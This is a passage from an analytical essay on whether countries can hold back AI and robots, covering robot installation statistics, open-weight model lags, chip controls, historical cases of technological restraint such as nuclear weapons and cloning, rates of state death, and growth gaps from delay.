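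These figures are closer to a measure of how many people use AI than of how much they use it. Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe in three months counts as much as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Microsoft also estimates the figures by scaling up usage data from its own platforms to whole populations. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) cautions that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Using these figures to compare American and Chinese AI use would therefore be shaky.

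### Robots in China and the United States

Robots are easier to count. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, bringing the number in operation to 5 million. The federation also publishes robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Its latest available density figures are for 2024.

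| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 449 |

China installed about nine times as many robots as the United States, but it still had only about half as many in operation per manufacturing worker and ranked 22nd in the world on that measure. The ranking depends heavily on how one counts workers. The International Federation of Robotics had put China at 470 robots per 10,000 employees for 2023, ahead of Germany and Japan, but lowered that figure sharply after China's statistics bureau updated its labour data. At its current pace, China will close much of the gap with the United States within a few years.

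Robots are also far more concentrated than AI software. The five countries in the table have about a quarter of the world's people but installed roughly four fifths of the new robots in 2025. India, which has more people than any of them, installed about 10,500.

Some of this reflects government policy. In Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the federation's president, Jane Heffner, credits a national robotics strategy begun ten years ago with China's success in modernising its industry. Chinese suppliers now provide 55 per cent of the robots that factories there install. But the federation also cites labour shortages caused by an ageing population, and China's large electronics and car industries would have bought many robots under any strategy. Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026) reports that installations in the European Union fell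 by 11 per cent. Automation is clearly advancing at different speeds in different places, but nobody has isolated how much of the contrast comes from policy.

### Copying software and building machines

Once a company has trained an AI model, making another copy costs almost nothing. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so it can reach every country with an internet connection on the day of its release, and no government can recall the files afterwards.

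Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity, where a lead may matter more to governments.

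A lag of a few months is very short compared with the average adoption lag of 42 years, or even the internet's 6. This supports the premise that AI software will reach every country able to use it. But the lag is short partly because a few companies, many of them Chinese, choose to give away models that cost a great deal to train. They could stop, or their governments could stop them. The comparison also leaves out the stronger models that leading laboratories have not released. And in a contest where capabilities change quickly, even a few months' lag may be a large disadvantage.

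Downloading a model is also much cheaper than running it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, so running one copy requires at least five AI chips if each has 200 gigabytes of memory. A country that wanted to use the model in every office and ministry would need many thousands of chips and the electricity to power them.

A few companies control the supply of advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print their finest features. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China, though it has revised the rules several times. According to Microsoft's diffusion report of November 2025, the United States and China together had 86 per cent of the world's data centre capacity.

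Some governments can therefore use chips to influence how much AI other countries can use. Countries without data centres can rent computing power from abroad, but they may lose it if the provider or its government withdraws the service. Chip restrictions may work for years rather than decades, because they give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry and because more efficient models need fewer chips for the same work. While the restrictions last, a country can have full access to the software and still lack the chips to use it at the scale needed for a large economic or military advantage.

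The physical constraint on robots is even tighter. Each one needs motors, gearboxes, sensors and someone to install it, then spare parts and repairs. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. At that rate, making one robot for each of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take more than 4,000 years. If production doubled every year from 2029, it would take about 12 years. Few people expect either rate, and full automation might need fewer robots than there are workers, since a machine can work at night. The calculation mainly shows how much the timing depends on whether factories can expand robot production exponentially, perhaps with robots building robots. That depends on mines, power stations and construction permits, over which governments have considerable control.

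### Users and citizens

Americans are using more AI, but most want its development to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, found that 64 per cent of US adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 per cent said AI was developing too slowly.

Microsoft estimates that 33 per cent of Americans use AI, and 64 per cent of adults think it is moving too fast. These figures do not establish that AI is spreading against the will of the population, because the users could in principle all come from the other 36 per cent. Many people almost certainly both use AI and think it is moving too fast, but only a survey that asked the same people both questions could show how many.

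Someone could also be in both groups without being inconsistent. A commuter can drive to work every day and still vote for a tax on traffic, because if they alone gave up the car, they would lose an hour and the roads would be as full as before. Similarly, a student who stops using a chatbot loses its help and has no noticeable effect on the pace of AI development. Some users have less choice, because their employer requires AI or their colleagues' use of it has raised the amount of work expected. As users, people decide what is best for them given what everyone else does, but as citizens they can say what they would like everyone to do. Their use of AI is therefore poor evidence that they approve of the pace. Calling the pace "too fast" is equally poor evidence that they want to do without the technology, since it could mean anything from a wish for better safety tests to a wish for a ban.

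The case that competition overrules the population would be stronger with evidence that most people favour a particular measure, such as a licence for training large models, and that the government is holding back only because of foreign rivals. The AP-NORC figures cover neither point. A government can also ignore a majority for domestic reasons, for example because companies lobby well or because voters care more about prices and healthcare. In such cases the country's own institutions overrule the population, and a different way of making decisions might give a different result. Local votes on data centres give some Americans a more direct say as citizens, but these votes can't set the pace at which laboratories develop AI.

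## Have societies ever gone without a useful technology?

People who want AI to develop more slowly can succeed only if societies are able to choose not to develop or deploy a technology within their reach. Barnett and colleagues think societies cannot do this when the technology brings a large enough advantage. They base this partly on the history of invention and partly on failed bans.

### Simultaneous invention

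In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the method that smelters still use to make aluminium. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. Barnett and colleagues add the jet engine, which Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each first ran in the spring of 1937. The sociologist Robert Merton concluded that multiple discoveries are normal in science and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. Kelly (2010) reports in *What Technology Wants* that the psychologist Dean Simonton mapped parallel discovery across 1,546 cases and found the inventors to be more or less interchangeable.

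This is good evidence that few inventors are indispensable. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, the world would have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. Similarly, if one AI laboratory doesn't pursue a promising method, another will probably try it.

But a list of multiple discoveries includes only things people discovered, so it cannot show how many possible inventions nobody made. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this with apples. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, about 264 apples will have two or more hands on them, but about 368 will have none. If everyone reached five times, fewer than one apple in a hundred would be left untouched. So simultaneous invention can be common even if some inventions are long delayed. It points to eventual discovery only if many people keep looking, and a ban can reduce their number.

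Hall and Héroult were also less independent than they seem. Hall learned about aluminium at Oberlin College from Frank Jewett, who had studied at Göttingen, where Friedrich Wöhler, one of the first chemists to isolate the metal, was a professor. The economic historian Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, argues that this shared background knowledge matters more than any individual. He thinks that if the West had never discovered electricity, other cultures would not eventually have developed the light bulb. Two inventors who draw on the same knowledge therefore provide much less evidence than two societies that developed separately. Mokyr adds that a society may have the knowledge without turning it into a working technique, or have the technique and choose not to use it.

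The first of these uncertainties is largely settled for AI. Thousands of people in many countries already understand how to build large models, so Mokyr's argument gives little reason to expect that nobody will think of the next steps. His argument leaves open whether societies will pay for those steps and use the results.

### Did isolated civilisations converge?

Societies that had no contact with each other provide better evidence. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids, used currency and had monarchs, hereditary nobles and standing armies. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

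The comparison suggests that large farming societies run into similar problems and often solve them in similar ways, but it rests on a list of similarities, and one could just as easily list differences. The Incas ran an empire of perhaps ten million people without wheeled vehicles and used knotted cords in place of writing. Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, and that the Maya built a causeway more than sixty miles long but travelled it on foot. The usual explanation is that Mexico had no suitable draught animals. Drago rejects this because people could have pushed wheelbarrows. Porters on steep paths might not have gained much from them, however.

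Societies with similar technology could also have different governments. The Aztecs' neighbour and enemy Tlaxcala had much the same tools and weapons, but several lords ruled it jointly. Cortés compared it to Venice and Genoa because it had no supreme ruler.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on law and AI governance, thinks that determinists exclude too many societies from the comparison. In *No True Scotland*, a 2026 essay in his series on technological contingency, he observes that it is circular to define a "civilisation" as a society with certain technologies and then find that all civilisations developed them. Cahokia, near present-day St Louis, was a complex and hierarchical society without writing. The evidence also survives unevenly. In the second century the Kushans built wooden towers at least 400 feet high near modern Peshawar, and lightning eventually burned them down. Maas answers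 the objection that only societies on the way to the industrial revolution matter by pointing out that historians still disagree about which earlier technologies that revolution required.

He also quotes a harder objection from Heilbroner, who came to think that technical change before capitalism looks more haphazard because no economic "force field" guided it. An Aztec ruler who did without carts faced no rival who had them, and when such a rival arrived, the Aztec state fell within two years. The differences among ancient societies show that many combinations of technology can work, but not that a society can keep a less competitive one once a stronger rival appears.

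The economist Clancy takes a middle position in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* He argues that existing technologies can be combined in an enormous number of ways, that inventors explore these combinations haphazardly, and that a technology with an early lead tends to keep it. But only a small share of those combinations may be useful, and people can discover the same regularities in nature by many routes. He concludes that policy can greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones will probably be invented eventually.

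### Maas's survey of abandoned technologies

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas described technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, often when contemporaries thought them inevitable. He counted about 160 candidate cases and said many needed much more analysis.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

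The obvious objection is that many of these technologies were bad ideas. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding, and long-range missiles did the same job better. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to its image, since buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring. But petrol holds several hundred times as much energy per kilogram as the lead-acid batteries of the time, which seems a sufficient reason to prefer it for a long drive. He also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, but the shoguns restricted guns more than they banned them, and many villages kept guns to protect their crops.

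Maas anticipates this objection and agrees that some governments stopped because they thought a technology would not work or would cost too much. But he warns that people forget the weapons states did not build, and easily assume afterwards that an abandoned project was never viable. He attributes other cases to political instability, rivalry between agencies or diplomatic bargaining. In a few, he thinks decision-makers did hold back because of risk, treaty commitments, reputation or public pressure.

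"A few" is a small share of the survey's 160 entries. The survey also doesn't count the useful technologies that societies adopted without hesitation, so it cannot show how often restraint happens. Many entries concern a single country, and a technology that one country abandons may still spread from another.

### Nuclear power

Countries with access to the same nuclear technology have made opposite choices about it. After the 1973 oil crisis, France ordered dozens of reactors, which now supply about two thirds of its electricity. Austria finished a plant at Zwentendorf but never switched it on, because 50.5 per cent of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, also after a referendum, and Germany closed its last in 2023.

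CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, blames the German closures for greater dependence on Russian fossil fuels. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how societies treat powerful technologies, estimates that resistance to nuclear power costs between $1 billion and $10 billion and causes between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths a year. Even $10 billion is small next to the economies concerned.

Economics, as well as public opposition, held back nuclear power in the United States. Utilities began cancelling reactors several years before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected.

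AI is now weakening this restraint. CNAS calls limited access to nuclear power a critical bottleneck for AI development, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a Three Mile Island reactor that its owner planned to restart. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that the AI arms race is undermining nuclear safety regulation. If so, countries could do without nuclear power while coal and gas met their needs, but competition over AI has made it harder to continue.

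### Nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ten states have built nuclear weapons. The United States (1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964) tested theirs openly. Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, probably had a bomb by about 1967. India first tested a device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. South Africa secretly built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. It is the only state to have given up nuclear weapons it made itself. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia by 1996, though Moscow had always controlled the launch codes.

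Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, and most of these governments stopped. Sweden gave up its plans in the 1960s as public opposition grew and the military worried about the cost to its other forces. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop by threatening to withdraw its support. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 in exchange for better relations with the West, and war and inspections ended Iraq's. In several of these cases, stronger states pushed for restraint because they wanted to keep their advantage, so competition between states can hold a technology back as well as spread it.

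The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970, turned this mixture of choice and pressure into a general rule. It allows the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 to keep their arsenals, but obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Almost every state has joined, apart from India, Pakistan and Israel. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, is the only member to have gone on to build a bomb.

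In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 states might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Six states acquired them in the 22 years up to 1967, and only four have done so in the nearly six decades since. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty explains only part of this slowdown, because American and Soviet alliances protected many of the states most likely to build a bomb, and the governments most willing to sign were those that did not want one. The treaty probably helped most by giving governments information about each other. A government that would build a bomb only out of fear that its neighbour was building one can hold back if inspectors can check.

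*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons researchers have drawn from the history of nuclear weapons. One, from Boudreaux and others, is that a proposal that locks in one nation's technological lead cannot look fair to its rivals. Yet nearly every state signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which locked in the lead of five nations. This suggests that states will accept an unequal agreement if it makes them safer. But the five have not disarmed. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) treats the bomb as a case of lock-in, where states come to rely on a dangerous technology and find it very hard to give up.

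### Human cloning and germline editing

Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a Chinese team announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. This is the closest thing to a worldwide refusal of a technology, and it has held without a binding global treaty. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, but the United States has no federal ban.

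Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning looks like a counterexample, but they argue that it would take many decades, if not centuries, to give a country a meaningful advantage. They seem right, because a government that cloned its best physicists would have to wait at least twenty years for the clones to grow up, and the clones might not choose physics. Most cloned animal embryos also fail to develop, and few parents want a clone. Societies have lost very little so far by going without cloning.

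Germline editing, which changes the DNA of embryos in ways their descendants can inherit, has more obvious uses. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison, and China made the practice a crime. No rival government hurried to catch up, so a single defector was not enough to start a race.

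That restraint may be temporary, since several American start-ups were working on embryo editing by 2025. For now, parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually screen their embryos instead. Any effect of editing on the wider population would take generations.

### Export controls on machinery and encryption

Parliament prohibited exports of textile machinery from 1774 and had restricted the emigration of skilled workers before that. Barnett and colleagues say that smugglers defeated Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, though they misdate it to the early nineteenth century. Despite these laws, a merchant near Düsseldorf opened a mechanised spinning mill in the 1780s. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in a Derbyshire mill, sailed to America in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, about two decades after Richard Arkwright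 patented the design. Parliament let skilled workers leave freely from 1824 and repealed the machinery ban in 1843.

Strong encryption spread quickly despite US export controls. The United States classed it as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon appeared abroad. The government investigated him for about three years but never charged him. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let officials obtain the keys to encrypted calls, but it abandoned the idea within a few years. It lifted most of the export controls in 2000, after pressure from software companies and court cases over whether publishing code is free speech.

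The controls did, however, lead American companies to sell deliberately weakened encryption abroad. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into using this encryption, which was by then obsolete.

British manufacturers used the machines and Americans could use strong encryption at home, so neither society went without a useful technology. Their governments were trying to deny it to others, and they failed because people could carry it in their memory or send it over a telephone line. Advanced chips are harder to move and copy, so these precedents are more relevant to AI software than to the hardware it runs on.

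In a third example, Catholic monarchies licensed printing presses, with more mixed results. Protestantism spread across northern Europe but won few converts in Spain, where the Inquisition policed believers as well as books.

### Can anything count against the substitutes test?

Barnett and colleagues' substitutes test and their point about cloning together imply that restraint can last only where a technology has a close substitute or brings a small or slow advantage. Nuclear power, cloning and germline editing fit this prediction. The failed export controls also fit, although they were attempts to deny a technology to others rather than to go without it.

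Nuclear weapons are harder to reconcile with the test. Several countries built them, as it predicts, but more than twenty other governments started or considered a programme and then stopped. A defender could reply that the prediction concerns the world as a whole, which has had the bomb since 1945. That version may well be true, but it no longer implies that any particular country must adopt the technology. A defender could also say that American protection gave South Korea and others a substitute for their own bombs. This is plausible, but it means that governments can create substitutes through alliances and treaties, so whether a substitute exists does not depend on the technology alone.

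*What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023) draws on two other case studies that could count against the test. One concerns challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts estimates that not using them against COVID-19 lost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in value and between 100,000 and a million lives. Britain did infect volunteers in 2021, but it did so to study the disease and was already vaccinating its population by then. The other case is geoengineering, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts values it at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, and reports that opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back even experiments.

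Ordinary trials can replace challenge trials, but they may take longer, and nothing else is likely to cool the planet as quickly as geoengineering. If the estimates are roughly right, societies have passed up very large benefits. But many of those benefits would have gone to everyone, so no country would have gained much on its rivals by acting first. This suggests a better version of the test, in which restraint is hardest when one country's gain is another's loss.

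With that change, we could challenge the claim by showing that every capable state had gone without such a technology for a set period, perhaps thirty years. Barnett and colleagues set no such period. They say that we learn relatively little from one generation without cloning, but not how many generations we would need to learn more. Fisher and Severini describe such disputes as philosophical disagreements about the history of technology more than disagreements about the machines.

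### Steering the direction of technology

Drago replies to Barnett and colleagues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, without banning any, by speeding up the safer ones. This strategy is called differential technological development. His main example is renewable energy. Governments paid for solar and wind power when neither could compete with coal. From 2000, Germany guaranteed the owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for twenty years, and Chinese manufacturers with state support later built factories on an enormous scale.

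Producing more solar panels made them cheaper. If the price falls by 20 per cent each time total production doubles, ten doublings reduce it to about 11 per cent of the original price. Renewables provided about a third of all electricity in 2024 and made up close to half of generating capacity. Drago writes that they now provide close to half of all electricity, but his argument still holds with the lower figure.

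The history of solar power weakens the substitutes test. Solar power was not a cheap substitute for coal in 1990. It became one because governments and companies spent decades bringing its price down. A country that wants to restrain a technology can therefore start by paying for an alternative.

Drago wants AI tools that make people more productive without replacing them. He proposes models that work only for their individual users, cheap models that small firms can run themselves, and powerful systems for narrow purposes, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. He expects companies that sell to individuals to have more customers than those that sell automation, and so to learn faster. He also thinks this has to happen soon, while ordinary people still earn enough to be an attractive market. Drago's company builds such tools and Mechanize works on automation, so each side has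 a commercial interest in its position.

The comparison with solar power has a weakness. Electricity is the same whether it comes from a solar panel or a coal plant, so a buyer needs only to compare prices. Solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, but a worker with an AI tool still has to be paid a wage, which no such process reduces. Drago's case also relied on AI agents being poor in October 2025, and a year later they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Governments could still favour human workers through taxes, subsidies or rules that reserve certain decisions for people. But a country that did this alone would have to keep paying for it, whereas solar power eventually became cheap enough that nobody had to pay extra for it.

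### Delay and prevention

| What governments or scientists held back | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| British machinery exports | 1774 to 1843, though foreign mills had the machines within about 20 years | Smuggling, emigration and pressure for free trade |
| American exports of strong encryption | Until 2000, though copies circulated abroad from 1991 | Free software, business pressure and court cases |
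| Nuclear power in Austria | 48 years so far | Still in place |
| Nuclear power in Italy | 36 years so far | Still in place, though the government has moved to allow new reactors |
| Nuclear weapons in Sweden | About 60 years so far | Still in place |
| Nuclear weapons in South Africa | About 35 years so far | Still in place |
| Human cloning worldwide | About 30 years so far | Still in place |
| Germline editing worldwide | About 6 years after scientists developed CRISPR, the editing tool that He used | One scientist's defection, followed by tighter rules |

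Governments that tried to deny a technology to others delayed its spread by a few years or decades, while governments that chose to go without one have often kept to that decision throughout the period observed. None of these cases kept the whole world from a technology that would quickly have put one country ahead of its rivals. The record therefore supports Barnett and colleagues' forecast that such technologies will arrive somewhere, but not their further conclusion that every country has to adopt them.

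Delay can be valuable even when prevention is impossible. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that people cannot undo and can learn about either by using it or by waiting. Going slowly lets society stop later if the technology proves too dangerous. In an invented example, a technology has an 80 per cent chance of bringing a benefit of 20 and a 20 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100. Adopting it at once is worth −4 on average. If a delay reduces the value by 2 but reveals which outcome to expect, waiting is worth 14 on average, because society can refuse the harmful version. If the delay reveals nothing, it only reduces the value.

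Some critics of pausing a technology expect progress to speed up afterwards and cancel the delay. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for this pattern and found only one case in which an outside interruption led to faster growth. Optical cables also caught up with their earlier trend after a pause, but technical problems had caused that pause.

Maas expects restraint to be harder for AI than for many of the technologies in his survey. He argues that restraint has been easier when development was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. AI companies can sell each model while they build the next, and laboratories in several countries are competing to build them. In 2022, Maas thought public aversion to AI was weak or absent, but it is now easier to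 find, at least in the United States.

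## What happens to countries that fall behind?

Austria, Sweden and South Africa each gave up a powerful technology, and all three are still independent. According to the argument from competition, countries that hold back from AI will fare worse because rivals will sweep them aside. Taken literally, this means they would cease to exist as independent states. Political scientists have studied how often states lose their independence and which states do.

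### How states die

*State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) is the first systematic study of the question. Fazal defines "state death" as a state formally losing control of its foreign policy to another state. Annexation counts, and so does military occupation, even if the borders don't change.

In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Fazal reports that between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, or about 43 in all. About a quarter of all states ended violently. The world then had about a third as many states as it has now. If there were 65 at any one time, all at equal risk, each had roughly a 40 per cent chance of disappearing within a century.

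Some states were in more danger than others, and Fazal used event-history analysis to find out which. Medical researchers use the same method to study how long patients live. It uses yearly data on each state to estimate how much a characteristic, such as having an ally, changes the state's risk of dying in the next year, given that it has survived so far. States that survive to the end of the study also provide evidence, since they could have died in any of those years and didn't.

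Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, have been significantly more likely than other states to lose their independence. Each rival fears that the other will take the territory in between, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea after wars with China and Russia.

Countries have almost never been eliminated by force since 1945. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975, but when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out within months.

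Fazal also found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. She counts the Allied occupations of Germany and Japan in 1945 as state deaths, although both countries had been great powers a few years before. Weak states often survive. The American economy is about 300 times the size of Costa Rica's, and Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948. Wealth gaps as large as those full automation might create therefore already exist, and most have not led to conquest.

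Even conquest is often temporary. About half the states that lost their independence by force after 1816 later regained it, and Fazal identifies nationalist resistance as an important predictor of their return.

A foreign power can overthrow a government without annexing the country. Vietnam installed a new government in Cambodia after invading in 1978 and claimed almost no territory, and the United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq without redrawing their borders. This kind of intervention matters more than annexation to whether people can keep the government they choose.

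Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, studied a larger set of cases. He counts any state-like group that controls a populated territory as a state, whether or not other governments recognise it. He also finds that strength is unrelated to state death, and that winning conflicts is not associated with longer survival. Gleditsch, a political scientist who reviewed the book, reports that defeat does raise the risk of death. He calls Lemke's definition unconventional because it includes cases where a territorial rival takes over from a government. The wider definition is partly an advantage for a question about governance, because it covers the end of some governments as well as the end of countries.

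### Why conquest became rare, and whether it could return

Fazal credits the decline of conquest mainly to a norm against taking another state's territory by force. The United States helped write this norm into the United Nations Charter and was strong enough to enforce it. She adds that nuclear weapons gave the great powers a reason to avoid war, and that trade let countries obtain foreign resources without fighting for them.

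Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, doubts that the norm against conquest did much to restrain governments. His more comprehensive data confirm that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had found. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then occupied large territories. Now they more often seize a small area with few people and no garrison, then try to avoid a war. Such seizures have not declined, so Altman concludes that the risk of war, rather than respect for borders, holds governments back.

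If he is right, weak countries are safe mainly because an attacker would suffer heavy losses. AI could change that, because a government that could send machines instead of soldiers might find a war much easier to justify at home, even if the Charter prohibits it.

Several scholars think the norm is weakening anyway. In *Conquest Is Back* (2025), Fazal warns that other powers may be more tempted to fight wars of conquest if Russia keeps parts of Ukraine, especially if other countries recognise the transfer. In *Might Unmakes Right* (2025), Hathaway and Shapiro see a similar danger in President Trump's threats to back territorial claims with force.

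Schultz is less alarmed in *Holding the World Together?* (2025). He estimates that 80 per cent of pairs of neighbouring states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Only 24 pairs, or 7 per cent, have an active dispute that has turned military in the past twenty years. New disputes are very rare between neighbours who have gone twenty years without one. Schultz therefore expects the main danger to be at borders that governments already contest, which would put Taiwan at much greater risk than Portugal.

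### Why copying is faster than elimination

If rivals rarely destroy states, competition has to change them in some other way. Research on much smaller societies suggests that competition had to work in other ways even where groups often died out.

Clans in the New Guinea highlands fought frequently, and defeated clans sometimes broke up. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used anthropologists' records of these conflicts to ask how fast a helpful custom could spread if it spread only because groups without it died out. *The New Guinea Puzzle*, by Turchin, reports their calculation that 18 per cent of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation among the Mae Enga, one of their strongest cases. Even with extinction rates like those in their sample, they estimated that a custom would need 500 to 1,000 years to reach most groups.

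A simple calculation shows why it takes so long. Suppose that one clan in ten has the custom, that 18 per cent of the clans without it die out each generation while those with it all survive, and that clans with it fill every vacant place. The share of clans without the custom then falls from 90 to about 10 per cent in 11 generations, or 275 years. Real clans also die out for reasons unrelated to the custom, which slows the process further.

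On Fazal's figures, about 13 per cent of states died every 25 years between 1816 and 1945, not far below the rate for Mae Enga clans. Since then the rate has been close to zero. Comin and Mestieri's trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1970 took about 16 years to reach a typical non-Western country, which is too fast for the elimination of states to explain much of the spread.

Copying is faster because it doesn't require a group to lose a war first. A group that sees its neighbours prosper can adopt their custom within a few years and then become an example to others. Boyd and Richerson, in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, used a mathematical model to show that imitation can spread such customs quickly under plausible conditions. Even in New Guinea, most members of a clan that went "extinct" survived its defeat, fled and joined other groups,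 as Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) note in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*.

Countries can copy machines more easily than institutions. An engineer can buy a foreign robot and take it apart, but outsiders seldom see a whole system of rules at work, and a government cannot test a constitution on a few volunteers. If competition leads countries to copy each other, their factories and armies should therefore become similar sooner than their parliaments and courts.

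### A delay is not the same as slower growth

A country that neither dies nor copies its rivals may simply become poorer than they are. If two economies start out equal and grow continuously at rates g₁ and g₂, then after t years the first is larger than the second by a factor of

e^((g₁ − g₂) × t)

If two economies start at the same size and one grows 3 percentage points a year faster, which would be a large gap by historical standards, it takes about 77 years to become ten times as large as the other. With a gap of 18 points, for example 20 per cent growth against 2, it takes about 13 years.

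Suppose a country follows the same growth path as its rival but two years later. If both economies grow at 3 per cent a year, the rival's output is about 6 per cent larger. If both grow at 30 per cent, it is 1.8 times as large. In both cases the ratio of the rival's output to the country's stays the same because the two economies grow equally fast, whereas if the country's growth were permanently slower, the ratio would keep rising.

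| How many times as large the leader is | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year delay, both growing at 3% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Two-year delay, both growing at 30% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Growth permanently 3 points slower | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Growth permanently 18 points slower | 6 | 37 | 221 |

A two-year moratorium causes a delay, whereas a permanent ban on robots would probably slow growth for as long as rivals kept finding new uses for them. Opponents of a pause sometimes treat the delay as if it were this longer slowdown. They have a stronger case when growth is very fast, because a two-year delay at 30 per cent growth opens as large a gap as growing 3 points more slowly for twenty years. A leading country might also use a temporary advantage to gain a permanent one, for instance by buying up scarce chips or by attacking while it can.

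### How fast could AI make an economy grow?

Gaps of 18 points would require growth that no large economy has ever sustained. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several forecasts with the world economy's historical growth of about 2 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more by the end of the decade. In the baseline scenario of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, full automation takes 20 years. The comparison puts the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of the gain from AI at only 1.25 per cent of output in total over ten years, or about 0.12 per cent a year.

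The case for very fast growth usually begins with AI research. If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, each advance would supply more and better researchers, who would speed up the next one. But new ideas also get harder to find, so whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that, if recent returns to research held up and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. It finds mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent this, and judges that the productivity gains needed to start the process have not arrived but are probably close.

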